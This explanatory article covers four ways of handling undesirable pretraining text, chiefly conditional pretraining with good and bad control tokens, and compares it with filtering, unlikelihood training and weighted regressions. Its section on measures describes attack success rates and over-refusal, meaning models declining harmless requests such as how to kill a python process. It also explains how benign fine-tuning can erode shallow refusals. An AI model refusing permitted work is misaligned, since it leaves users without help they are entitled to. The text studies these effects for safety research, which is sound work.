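# Conditional pretraining with control tokens and native refusal data

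## Four ways to handle undesirable training text

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. It learns from trillions of words, many of them copied from the web, which contains abuse, private addresses, instructions for dangerous acts and badly styled code. *Undesirable text* here means any training text that a developer does not want the model to imitate.

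A developer can delete undesirable text before training, label it, rewrite it in a safer frame and add examples of refusal, or leave it in and correct the model later. Labelling is the basis of *conditional pretraining*, in which the model trains on labelled text and learns what kind of writing follows each label. *Native refusal data*, which accompanies rewriting, consists of synthetic dialogues, mixed into the corpus, in which a speaker declines a harmful request and gives reasons.

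### From web text to an assistant

Before training, software cuts the corpus into *tokens*: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. They come from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 250,000 entries for most of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every entry, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the *cross-entropy loss*:

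$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. The lower the probability the model gave a token, the more that token adds to the sum. With natural logarithms, a token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.61.

*Pretraining* is this exercise at full scale. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, and four of the smaller models were trained on about 22 trillion. Pretraining uses most of the computing budget and gives the model most of its knowledge. Many developers, including K2-Horizon's, then add a *mid-training* stage, which uses the same objective on a smaller, more carefully chosen corpus.

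The product is a *base model*, which can only be relied on to continue text. If it receives a question, it may answer it or produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the developer trains it on pairs of instructions and good responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the loss is computed only on the response tokens, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Many pipelines then add learning from preferences. In the usual form, described in *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, people rank several answers to one prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimization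 drops the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Post-training is brief compared with pretraining. According to *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), current practice leaves the final 1% of training tokens for alignment.

### Why a model imitates the bad parts too

The training loss is computed the same way for facts and insults. If the next words in the corpus are an insult, the model lowers its loss by giving them a higher probability, just as it would for the date of a battle.

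That does not make a base model uniformly rude. It predicts what comes next *in this kind of text*, and it has to infer the kind from the context. Castillo and colleagues illustrate this with a corpus drawn from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Writing $f$ for the source, the prediction is a weighted average:

$$p(x_t \mid \text{context}) = \sum_f p(x_t \mid \text{context}, f)\; p(f \mid \text{context})$$

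Suppose an insult has probability 0.001 as the next token on Wikipedia and 0.05 on Reddit. If the context suggests a 90% chance of Wikipedia and a 10% chance of Reddit, the insult's probability is about 0.006. Whoever writes the context can change these odds. A few sentences of forum banter might shift them to 20% Wikipedia and 80% Reddit, raising the insult's probability to about 0.04, nearly seven times as high.

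The same mechanism applies to program code. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that a model prompted with sloppy code is likely to continue with sloppy code. This satisfies the training objective even when the user wants good code.

### One page, four treatments

Take an invented web page of four sentences:

> The council closed Mill Bridge to cars on Monday. Traffic on the ring road has doubled since. Everyone who voted for this is a brainless parasite. The next public meeting is on 12 March.

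Deletion, or *filtering*, can remove text in units of different sizes. A developer could cut only the third sentence, but filters commonly accept or reject whole documents, which would remove the details about the bridge, the traffic and the meeting date along with the insult. People who favour deletion argue that an attacker will struggle to extract knowledge that a model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to dangerous biological knowledge in open-weight models. Anyone can download and retrain these models, so the developer cannot rely on safeguards around them.

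A developer who marks the page keeps all four sentences and puts a *control token* before each *segment*, the unit of text that gets one label, which here is a sentence. The token labels the insult as bad and the other three sentences as good. At generation time, the developer supplies the good token. Korbak and colleagues believe a model should learn from undesirable text because removing it makes the corpus smaller and less varied. They also believe human preferences should shape the model from the start of training, so that it never learns habits that developers must later remove.

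Rewriting changes the words. In *recontextualization*, another language model might turn the third sentence into "Some residents insulted the people who voted for the closure, and abuse like this drives people out of local debate." This version keeps the fact that tempers ran high. The developer could also use the same sentence to generate native refusal data, such as a dialogue in which a user asks for a string of insults to send to the councillors, and the assistant declines, explains why, and offers to help draft an objection. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that deletion throws away facts worth keeping, such as the history of atrocities, and that a model should learn about such subjects from text that explains the harm. In their view, post-training hides what a model has absorbed without removing it, so the safer framing has to be present during pretraining.

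The remaining option is to leave the page as it is and correct the model later, through instruction tuning on civil answers, preference pairs in which the civil answer is preferred, or *activation steering*, which shifts the network's internal values while it generates text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that plenty of toxic text helps a model form a distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later methods can find and suppress with less damage to everything else. They would accept a ruder base model and judge the model after it has been corrected.

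In practice, developers combine these methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal details from the pretraining corpus, then doing a separate round of safety post-training. So the dispute is mostly about how much to rely on each method, and at which stage.

### From text to score to label

Three of the four courses need a machine that finds the undesirable text, because nobody can read trillions of tokens.

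A rule is enough to score some kinds of undesirable text. Korbak and colleagues ran a style checker over Python code and counted style-guide violations per character. They also counted pieces of personal data per character, using a tool that matches the patterns of email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, with a small trained model to spot names.

Abuse has no such pattern, so developers use a *classifier*, a model trained on examples labelled by people. Detoxify, the open classifier in Korbak and colleagues' toxicity experiments, was trained on online comments and returns a number between 0 and 1. In this literature, *toxicity* means only language that is rude or unreasonable enough to be likely to drive someone out of a conversation. Maini and colleagues wanted a wider notion of harm and had a language model grade web text from 0 to 5 against a written rubric. They took the higher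 of two automatic scores for each text because they preferred false alarms to misses.

A *threshold* turns the score into a label. If the classifier gives the parasite sentence 0.94 and the other three 0.02 each, any ordinary threshold marks only the insult as undesirable. A milder version, "Everyone who voted for this is a fool", might score 0.6, which is undesirable at a threshold of 0.5 and acceptable at 0.7. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also more innocent text. The result also depends on whether the threshold is applied to sentences or whole documents. Korbak and colleagues' filter averages the scores within a document, and the Mill Bridge page averages 0.25, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would keep the whole page, including the insult.

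Filters can also combine rules and classifiers in sequence. O'Brien and colleagues first search for documents that contain two or more terms from a keyword list, a step that takes little compute. In the fuller version of their pipeline, they then pass only the matching documents to a classifier.

A classifier that scores one text 0.7 and another 0.5 is more certain that the first is toxic, but the first isn't necessarily more toxic, as Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) stress in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. That certainty also depends on how common toxic text is assumed to be. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Perspective API, for years the standard toxicity scorer, normalizes its scores to a collection that is half toxic and half not. Real corpora have a very different mix. If only 4% of sentences in a corpus are toxic, then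 by Bayes' rule a score of 0.7 from a classifier that is accurate on an even split corresponds to about a 9% probability that the sentence is toxic. The classifier also sees the sentence alone, without the speaker, the target or the conversation. Perspective's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Measures of misbehavior

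The *average misalignment score* is the simplest measure. Korbak and colleagues have a model generate 4,096 short samples, usually with no prompt, score them with the same scorer that rated the training data, and take the mean. A mean of 0.01 can come from samples that all score 0.01 or from one vile sample in every hundred, and these two models would call for very different responses. A worse problem is that the scorer will miss the same kinds of abuse in the samples that it missed in the training data. Hartmann and colleagues devote much of their paper to this circularity.

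*Toxicity probability*, a measure from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), is the share of prompts for which at least one of the model's 25 continuations scores above 0.5 for toxicity. The result depends heavily on the number of continuations. A model that turns toxic in 1% of continuations, independently each time, would get 22%, and at 4% it would get 64%. A prompt that produces one mild insult counts as much as a prompt that produces 25 tirades. Welbl and colleagues add that the customary 20 tokens are often too few to judge, and that cutting a continuation off mid-word can leave a fragment that looks like an obscenity.

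For requests that are harmful in themselves, researchers use the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful prompts to which the model gives a harmful answer:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

$P_i$ is a prompt, $R_i$ is the response, and $J$ is a judge that returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a program that searches for set phrases. Base models do not follow instructions, so Maini and colleagues rewrote the requests as unfinished texts for the model to complete.

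Two attack success rates often measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing them: the underlying quantities must be comparable, and each rate must validly measure its own quantity. If one study samples one answer per prompt and another samples fifty and keeps the worst, their rates fail the first condition, even if both studies use the same model and prompts. A rate fails the second condition if the judge counts every answer without an apology as compliance. Comparing rates within a single study, where the prompts and judge stay fixed, is much safer.

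A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so studies also report the *over-refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a program. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two common test sets, XSTest with 250 handwritten prompts and OR-Bench with 80,000. Their harmless prompts are designed to look harmful, so the over-refusal rate on these sets doesn't estimate how often ordinary users are refused. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) detects refusals crudely, by comparing the opening of each reply with a list of stock refusals, and can miss a reply that starts politely and then withholds the answer. Maini and colleagues' judge has four grades, from helpful compliance to full refusal, so it can register an evasive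 answer.

### Measures of capability

An intervention that stops a model from producing abuse is no use if it ruins the model, so researchers also need to measure how much it harms the model's other abilities. The easiest check is cross-entropy loss on text held back from training. This measures how well the model predicts language in general, but not whether it can solve a problem or follow an argument. And if the held-back text contains insults, a model that gives insults a low probability will have a higher loss as a result.

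*Divergence from a reference model* asks how far a model has drifted from one already known to be capable. Korbak and colleagues used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as the reference for ordinary text and estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\pi(x)}\right]$$

To calculate this measure, researchers sample text from the reference model, compare the probabilities that the two models give each sample, and average the logarithm of the ratio. Zero means that the two distributions are identical. Since $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for every model under test, the measure ranks models in the same order as their loss on text generated by GPT-3. Korbak and colleagues concede that this introduces a bias. GPT-3 learned by plain imitation, so the measure favours models trained the same way and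 can penalize a change that does no harm to performance on real tasks. Benchmarks of reading, reasoning or programming are therefore also needed.

### Benign fine-tuning as a test

All of these numbers apply to a model at one moment, but companies and hobbyists routinely train finished models further on their own material. When the material is harmless, this is called *benign fine-tuning*. Maini and colleagues use GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

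In this test, the researchers measure the attack success rate, train the model on the mathematics data, and measure again with the same prompts and judge. Mathematics data doesn't teach a model to write malware, so if harmful answers become more common, the model must already have been able to produce them, and its refusals were shallow enough for unrelated training to weaken. Two models can therefore look equally safe at release but differ widely after a few more hours of training.

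The test can make a model look safer than it is, since a model that has drifted towards answering everything with sums will also give few harmful answers. It is also mild, because an attacker with the weights would fine-tune directly on dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues focused their experiments on that harder case.

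## The case for marking text with control tokens

People who mark undesirable text want a model to learn from it without imitating it. A forum thread full of insults also contains grammar, local facts and examples of how an argument unfolds, which can help a model write civil text. Korbak and colleagues therefore train on the whole corpus and use labels to choose which part of it the model imitates when it generates text. They add that deleting undesirable text can make a model less robust and amplify social biases, and that correcting a model after pretraining is difficult because large models are slow to forget their training data, and larger ones are slower still.

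Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, puts the idea in terms of Bayesian inference. A base model is a prior: it assigns a probability to every possible text. A judgement that a text is acceptable is evidence, and the developer wants the model conditioned on that evidence. In symbols:

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

Conditioning a language model on whether people would accept a text gives zero probability to any text they would always reject. Two texts that they would accept equally often keep the same relative odds, so the result is a model of the acceptable part of the web. Learning from preferences can approximate this conditioning after pretraining, while control tokens build it into pretraining.

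### From control codes to good and bad tokens

The technique predates its use for safety. In 2019 Keskar and colleagues released CTRL, a language model trained on documents that each began with a *control code*, such as the website or forum the text came from. A user could put a code in front of a prompt to get text in the style of that source.

CTRL's codes described a kind of text without rating it. Reinforcement learning offers a closer precedent for the rating. Researchers there often have recordings of behavior of mixed quality and want a system that does better than the average recording. In 2021, Chen and colleagues introduced the decision transformer, a sequence model trained on rewards, states and actions. At run time the operator supplies a high reward, and the model produces an action like those that accompanied high rewards in the recordings. Korbak and colleagues do the same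 with sentences in place of actions and a two-valued label in place of the reward.

Their procedure has five steps:

1. Split each document into segments: sentences for web text, lines for Python code.
2. Score each segment. The score $R(x^i)$ of segment $x^i$ is the negative of the toxicity probability, or of the number of violations per character for personal data and code style, so higher is better.
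3. Put a "good" token in front of the segment if its score reaches a threshold $t$, and a "bad" token otherwise. Leave a random 1% of sentences unlabelled.
4. Train on the labelled text with the ordinary next-token loss.
5. To generate, start with the good token and set the probability of both control tokens to zero from then on.

For code, the model may produce a good token before each new line. The developer strips these out afterwards, so only the bad token needs blocking.

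Writing $c^i$ for the label of segment $i$ and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, training maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots, c^{n}, x^{n})$$

which splits into two sums:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(c^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i}) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid c^{\le i}, x^{<i})$$

The first sum trains the model to predict a segment's label from the preceding text, and the second trains it to write a segment that fits the label. Blocking the bad token matters because the model learns to predict labels. Without blocking, a model continuing a quarrel could produce the bad token and then write an insult to match it.

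Labelling has a side effect: ordinary text contains no control tokens, so it is unlike the data of a model trained only on labelled text. Leaving 1% of sentences unlabelled reduced this effect, bringing the model slightly closer to GPT-3 while making its behavior only negligibly worse.

The thresholds were strict. For personal data and code, the threshold was zero, so a segment with a single detected violation got the bad token. For toxicity, a sentence counted as good only if its classifier score was below about 0.00056, and only about the safest 5% of sentences scored that low. The name "bad" is therefore misleading, because the token mostly preceded ordinary sentences whose scores were not quite low enough.

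In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) restate the general position as "conditioning, not suppression", but they reverse the default. During continued pretraining, they mark only hazardous sentences. They then fine-tune the model to refuse hazardous questions whenever the mark is absent.

### Why label each sentence

CTRL attached its codes to whole documents. Korbak and colleagues found that labels on segments worked "substantially better", though they give no figures for the comparison. One possible reason is that a single label on a mixed document is a poor guide to the next sentence. On the Mill Bridge page, three of the four sentences are harmless and one calls the voters parasites. A good token on the whole page would teach the model that good text can contain such insults, while a bad token would teach it that traffic reports and meeting dates belong with abuse.

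Segment labels can also change in the middle of a document. On the Mill Bridge page, a good token and a meeting date come directly after the insult, which trains the model to write a civil sentence after an uncivil one. Developers need this when a user is rude and the reply must still be civil. With document labels, a good token would rarely appear on a page of abuse. Castillo and colleagues choose segment labels for a similar reason, which is to train the model on changes in the signal within a single document.

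### How a label changes the prediction

An unlabelled model predicts the same weighted average as in the Wikipedia and Reddit example, with bad and good text in place of the two sources and $c$ for the context:

$$p(x_t \mid c) = p(x_t \mid c, \text{bad})\,p(\text{bad} \mid c) + p(x_t \mid c, \text{good})\,p(\text{good} \mid c)$$

Take an invented case. The context is mildly heated, and the model puts the chance that the next sentence is bad at 0.3. In bad text the next token is a slur with probability 0.05, and in good text with probability 0.0005. The unlabelled model gives the slur

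$$0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.7 \times 0.0005 = 0.01535$$

Nearly 98% of that figure comes from the bad branch. When the developer supplies the good token, the bad branch disappears and the probability falls by a factor of about 31, to 0.0005. If the probabilities stayed the same for a hundred tokens, the unlabelled model would produce at least one slur in 79% of replies and the labelled model in 5%.

The gap widens as the context gets worse. If a user's abuse raises the chance of bad text to 0.9, the unlabelled model's figure triples to about 0.045. After a good token, the figure stays at 0.0005 because the developer has already set whether the text is good or bad, which the abuse would otherwise influence.

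The label removes the need to infer which kind of text comes next, but the remaining term, $p(x_t \mid c, \text{good})$, still depends on the context. A good sentence in the middle of a quarrel may quote the quarrel, and a classifier may wrongly pass some slurs there, so the true probability of a slur after a good token could be 0.002 in a hostile context and 0.0001 in a recipe. The arithmetic above holds this term constant across contexts.

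The other drawback comes from the fifth step of the procedure. For web text, the developer supplies the good token once, at the start, and then blocks both tokens. From the second sentence on, the model must again infer what kind of text it is in, though the good token and a probably civil first sentence should keep the odds in favor of civil text.

### The rival objectives

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four objectives that use the same scores but put no labels in the text. Each of these objectives changes how strongly the model learns to imitate a segment.

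Filtering imitates a document fully or leaves it out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Filt}}(x) = w(x)\,\log \pi_\theta(x)$$

The weight $w(x)$ is 1 when the document's average score is above the threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The model trained repeatedly on the remaining documents until it had processed as many tokens as the other models.

Unlikelihood training imitates the segments above the threshold and pushes down the probability of every token in the rest:

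$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x) = \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) > t} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) \le t}\; \sum_{j} \log\left(1 - \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{\le i}_{<j})\right)$$

Here $x^i_j$ is token $j$ of segment $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The objective penalizes the ordinary English in a bad sentence most. In "Everyone who voted for this is a brainless parasite", a model might give "for" a probability of 0.9 after "voted", and "parasite" a probability of 0.05. The penalty terms are $\log 0.1 = -2.30$ for the preposition and $\log 0.95 = -0.05$ for the insult. Training on the good sentences in the corpus then has to restore the probability of ordinary words like "for".

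Reward-weighted regression (RWR) has no threshold. It imitates everything, but gives low-scoring segments less weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x) = \sum_{i} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})\; \exp\left(R(x^i)/\beta\right)$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how steeply the weight falls. In the toxicity experiment, $\beta$ was 1 and scores ran from −1 to 0, so no weight could fall below $e^{-1} = 0.37$. The parasite sentence, with a toxicity of 0.94, would get a weight of 0.39, compared with 0.98 for its harmless neighbors. In the invented slur example, weights of this size would halve the probability, from 0.01535 to about 0.0077, whereas the good token divides it by 31.

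Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) replaces the raw score by an *advantage*, $A(x^i_j) = R(x^i) - V_\theta(x^i_j)$, where $V_\theta$ is the model's own running estimate of the score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x) = \alpha \sum_{i,j} \log \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{\le i}_{<j})\, \exp\left(A(x^i_j)/\beta\right) - (1-\alpha) \sum_{i,j} \left[V_\theta(x^i_j) - R(x^i)\right]^2$$

The second sum trains the estimate, and $\alpha$ here balances it against the first. Suppose the preceding text is so hostile that the model estimates a score of −0.9. An insult scoring −0.94 then gets a weight of 0.96, while a civil sentence scoring −0.02 gets 2.41. In a civil context, where the estimate is −0.02, the same insult gets 0.40 and the civil sentence gets 1. The civil sentence gets about 2.5 times the insult's weight in both contexts, as it would under plain reward weighting. As long as the estimate depends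 only on the preceding text, AWR changes how much each context counts in training but does little to change which continuation is favored within a context.

The arithmetic fits Korbak and colleagues' finding that the two regressions improved behavior only slightly and that conditional training gave the best overall trade-off. The four other methods also each produce a model with a single way of writing, so they have to suppress unwanted behavior across the whole model. A conditionally trained model keeps both a good and a bad way of writing and separates them by a token. This preserves its abilities but leaves the bad mode in the model.

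### How much a label has to convey

None of this works if the label adds nothing to the context. If every sentence in a corpus of abuse is bad, a bad token in front of each one is useless for prediction, and the model has no reason to learn what it means. Castillo and colleagues make this precise. Write $C$ for the context, $Y$ for the next segment and $F$ for its label. Without the label, the loss cannot fall below the entropy $H(Y \mid C)$, the uncertainty about the segment that remains once the context is known. With the label, the floor is $H(Y \mid C, F)$. Subtracting the second floor from the first gives the most that the label can lower the loss, a quantity called *conditional mutual information* and written $I(Y; F \mid C)$.

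A model can gain at most one bit per segment from a good-or-bad label that a classifier computes from the segment itself. The label provides 0.88 bits when the context leaves a 30% chance of bad text, and 0.08 bits when it leaves a 1% chance. A strict threshold makes good labels rare. If 5% of sentences are good and the context gives no hint which, the average label provides only 0.29 bits, but each good token provides 4.3 because it is rare. This is useful because the developer will use the good token.

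Research on *metadata conditioning*, which labels text with facts about its origin or quality, tests how detailed a label needs to be. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, a method that puts each page's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training and computes the loss only on the text. Training ends with a "cooldown" on pages without the domain. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks. A standard model averaged 55.7 with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7.

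The label's meaning did not matter for this gain, as long as pages from one source shared a label. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random string, the average was again 56.7. When they kept only the ending of each domain, such as "org", the gain was half as large.

The labels also steered the output. Starting a sample with Wikipedia's address lowered its average toxicity, more so for the MeCo model than for the standard one. The effect on the standard model fits the mixture account, because even a model trained without labels can use an address as context that makes encyclopedic text more likely. Invented addresses also steered the output. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

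Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found more mixed results with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Full web addresses sped up training, so that the model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard one trained on 100 billion. But this advantage appeared only when the test prompt contained five worked examples, and it nearly disappeared with none. Labels for quality, topic and format did not speed up training. The researchers also could not reproduce the gain from MeCo, possibly because their data, models and test software were different.

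*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, traced part of the failure to coarse labels. The quality label had only three levels, and the corpus already lacked the weakest pages. With the same quality scores in steps of a tenth, the model again needed only 60 billion tokens to match the 100-billion-token baseline. Labels with three levels still gave no benefit.

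A label can help steer a model's output even if it doesn't speed up training. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, topic and format labels did not speed up training but still gave effective control over what the model wrote. Similarly, a label with only two values, good and bad, can be far too coarse to teach a model anything about history and still separate abuse from other text.

Fan and colleagues also show how to strengthen a label after training. The model makes two predictions for each token, one with the label $f$ and one without, and the developer exaggerates the difference:

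$$\tilde{p}(x_t) \propto p(x_t \mid c) \left(\frac{p(x_t \mid c, f)}{p(x_t \mid c)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the label has no effect, and at $\gamma = 1$ it has its ordinary effect. They used $\gamma = 1.5$, which in the slur example would lower the probability from 0.0005 to about 0.00009, before rescaling to make the probabilities sum to one. The method needs a model that can also predict without a label, so they left 10% of their training text unlabeled.

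### When label and context disagree

In most training text the label and the context agree. Rude sentences follow rude sentences, for example, so a model can predict well from the context while making little use of the label. Developers depend on the label when the two conflict, as when a hostile prompt is paired with a good token, but that combination is rarer in the corpus. Castillo and colleagues splice segments so that the preceding text is a worse guide to what follows, which makes prediction depend more on the label. They also pass the labels through a separate control channel that the text cannot write to.

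A model that relies too much on labels performs worse when they are missing. When Gao and colleagues trained on labelled pages throughout and skipped the cooldown, the benchmark average without labels fell to 50.3, well below the average for standard training.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used artificial languages to isolate the cause. They generated training strings from 32 related grammars and began half of the strings with labels identifying the grammar. They then tested whether the model could continue an unlabelled string grammatically. Given the first five tokens, the model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time and the model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 tokens, they succeeded 82% and 83% of the time, respectively. A model trained with labels for only three of the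 five choices that define a grammar did worse than the model without labels on the short openings (7%) but better on the long ones (88%).

Their explanation uses the same mixture. A model that receives the label in training learns $p(x_t \mid c, f)$ well but gets less training on $p(f \mid c)$, the inference from context to label, which is easy only when the prompt is long. This would also explain why Fan and colleagues saw gains from web addresses only with five examples in the prompt. The problem is probably smaller for control tokens, because Korbak and colleagues include the labels in the loss, which trains the inference directly. A developer who always supplies the good token hardly needs the model to infer the label, but one who lets other people run the model without the token should test it without the token.

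An experiment by Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, bears on the claim that marking bad text can limit the harm it does when it stays in the corpus. Every token has two roles in training, first as a target the model learns to predict and then as context for predicting what follows. The researchers replaced about a tenth of the tokens in a corpus with words that were plausible after the preceding text, according to a small language model. This made the trained model worse at predicting clean text. They then tried two remedies at exactly the corrupted positions.

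The first remedy dropped those tokens from the loss, so that the model never learned to predict them. With it, a GPT-2 model did somewhat worse than with no remedy, and a SmolLM2 model did about the same. The second remedy was a *reliability flag*, a learned signal added to the model's input at each position to mark the token as reliable or unreliable. The model still learned to predict the bad words, but it could discount them when predicting later words. The flag recovered 39% of the damage for GPT-2 and 41% for SmolLM2.

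Dropping the loss on a bad word fails because the word stays in the context with nothing to mark it as wrong, and plausible wrong words do more harm as context than as targets. Yuan and colleagues found that inserted 32-token passages of machine-generated text also do more harm as context, so a flag might help there too, but they tested flags only on single words. They also knew exactly which positions were corrupted, and no classifier of real web text is that accurate. About 60% of the damage remained even with exact flags.

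## Marking tested against deletion: toxicity, personal data and code style

The experiments that supported marking over deletion date from 2023, and most of their models were tiny by 2026 standards. Korbak and colleagues used a network with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained each model on 3.32 billion tokens. Some of the smaller K2-Horizon models trained on about 6,600 times as much text. The documents for the toxicity and personal-data tasks came from the Pile, an open corpus of web pages, books, papers and code, while the code-style task used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub. On each task, the researchers compared plain imitation of the whole corpus with conditional training, filtering, unlikelihood training and the two weighted regressions.

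Most of these methods have their own settings, such as the threshold between good and bad. The researchers picked the settings that did best on the average misalignment score and on divergence from GPT-3, then reported their main results on the same two measures. This gives both filtering and marking a small advantage over plain imitation, which has no such settings.

### Fewer insults and fewer names

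The plain model's 4,096 samples had an average toxicity of 0.0141. The conditionally trained model's samples, generated with the good token at the start, averaged 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. Korbak and colleagues also estimated the expected highest score among 25 samples, which fell by a similar order of magnitude. Their sampling settings favoured likely tokens, which makes highly toxic samples rarer for every model in the comparison.

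Filtering came second to labelling on toxicity and personal data. Scores for both methods were still falling when training stopped, with no sign of levelling off, so a longer run might have widened or closed the gap. Labelling from the start also worked better than adding labels late in training. It made the models more resistant to hostile prompts but did not make them safe.

The conditionally trained model's personal-data score was 0.0013 detected items per character, or about one item every 770 characters. The detector counts the names of people, places and organizations, so this rate is less alarming than it would be if every item were a card number. The threshold on this task was zero, so any sentence with a detected name got the bad token. On the Mill Bridge page, a sentence reporting that the council closed the bridge could have been marked bad for naming it. A model that scores well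 here has partly learned to avoid proper nouns, which is a very blunt way to protect privacy.

### What the labels cost

Divergence from GPT-3 is an awkward measure of capability for a labelled model, because a model can score worse by following its label more closely. To compute the divergence, Korbak and colleagues put the good token in front of each GPT-3 sample and measured the probability the model gave the text. But GPT-3's samples include plenty of text that would not have earned a good token. An ideally conditioned model gives such text zero probability, and a single sample of this kind makes the divergence infinite.

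In the invented slur example, the good token lowers the slur's probability from 0.01535 to 0.0005, which adds 3.4 to the sum of log ratios each time GPT-3 produces that slur. Harmless text is penalized too, because only about the safest 5% of sentences received the good token in the toxicity task, and most of GPT-3's civil sentences would probably have missed that threshold.

Conditional training gave the best trade-off between toxicity and divergence from the reference model. On personal data and code, filtering led to more divergence than any other method. Some of this could be because the filtered model trained on the same documents several times, rather than because filtering removed subject matter.

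The researchers also ran ordinary capability tests, including LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. On LAMBADA, conditional training scored slightly above plain imitation for both the toxicity and personal-data tasks, while most of the other methods lost accuracy, especially for toxicity. Unlikelihood training did very badly on the toxicity task, as expected of a method that lowers the probability of common words along with insults.

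GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, comes closer to testing whether a model learns anything useful from undesirable text. The researchers fine-tuned each model on eight GLUE tasks and averaged the scores. The models don't generate text in these tasks, so the scores measure what they learned in pretraining separately from how they write.

| Training objective | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-data models |
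|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

For comparison, a network with no pretraining scored 53.4 on the same tasks, so conditional training and filtering both kept nearly all of the benefit of pretraining. The gaps between the two methods are 0.4 and 1.1 points, and the reported standard deviations run from about 0.5 to 0.9. Those deviations come from restarting the fine-tuning three times, so they leave out any variation a second pretraining run would have added. The table is good evidence that marking reduces what a model learns only slightly, but weak evidence that deletion reduces it substantially.

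The one clear drawback of marking was that, across 2,048 samples, the conditionally trained models used a narrower range of words than the plain ones. Filtering had the same effect to a lesser degree. Neither method made the text within a sample noticeably more repetitive, and no method caused a collapse. One would expect a narrower range if the good token mostly preceded the blandest twentieth of the corpus.

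### Code style, where deletion won

Filtering produced the fewest style violations in Python. It also did better on HumanEval, a test in which the model writes a function and a program checks whether it works. The usual score, pass@k, is the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. Plain imitation led by a wider margin on HumanEval than on the language tests. Filtering was the only method to close the gap, and it needed 100 attempts to do so. Conditional training did no better than the two weighted regressions, which had been among the weakest methods elsewhere.

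Korbak and colleagues report the HumanEval result as an exception without explaining it. One possible reason is that style tends to be a property of the whole file. A programmer who indents badly on line 10 will probably do so on line 200, and some violations depend on the lines before them. Keeping whole clean files suits that pattern better than labelling each line.

The test format may also have lowered the labelled model's score. In training, almost every line of code began with a control token. For HumanEval, the researchers supplied one good token at the start and then blocked both tokens, so the model had to write whole functions in a format it had hardly ever seen. In the style test, by contrast, the model could produce a good token before each new line. Running HumanEval the same way would have shown how much of the deficit came from the format.

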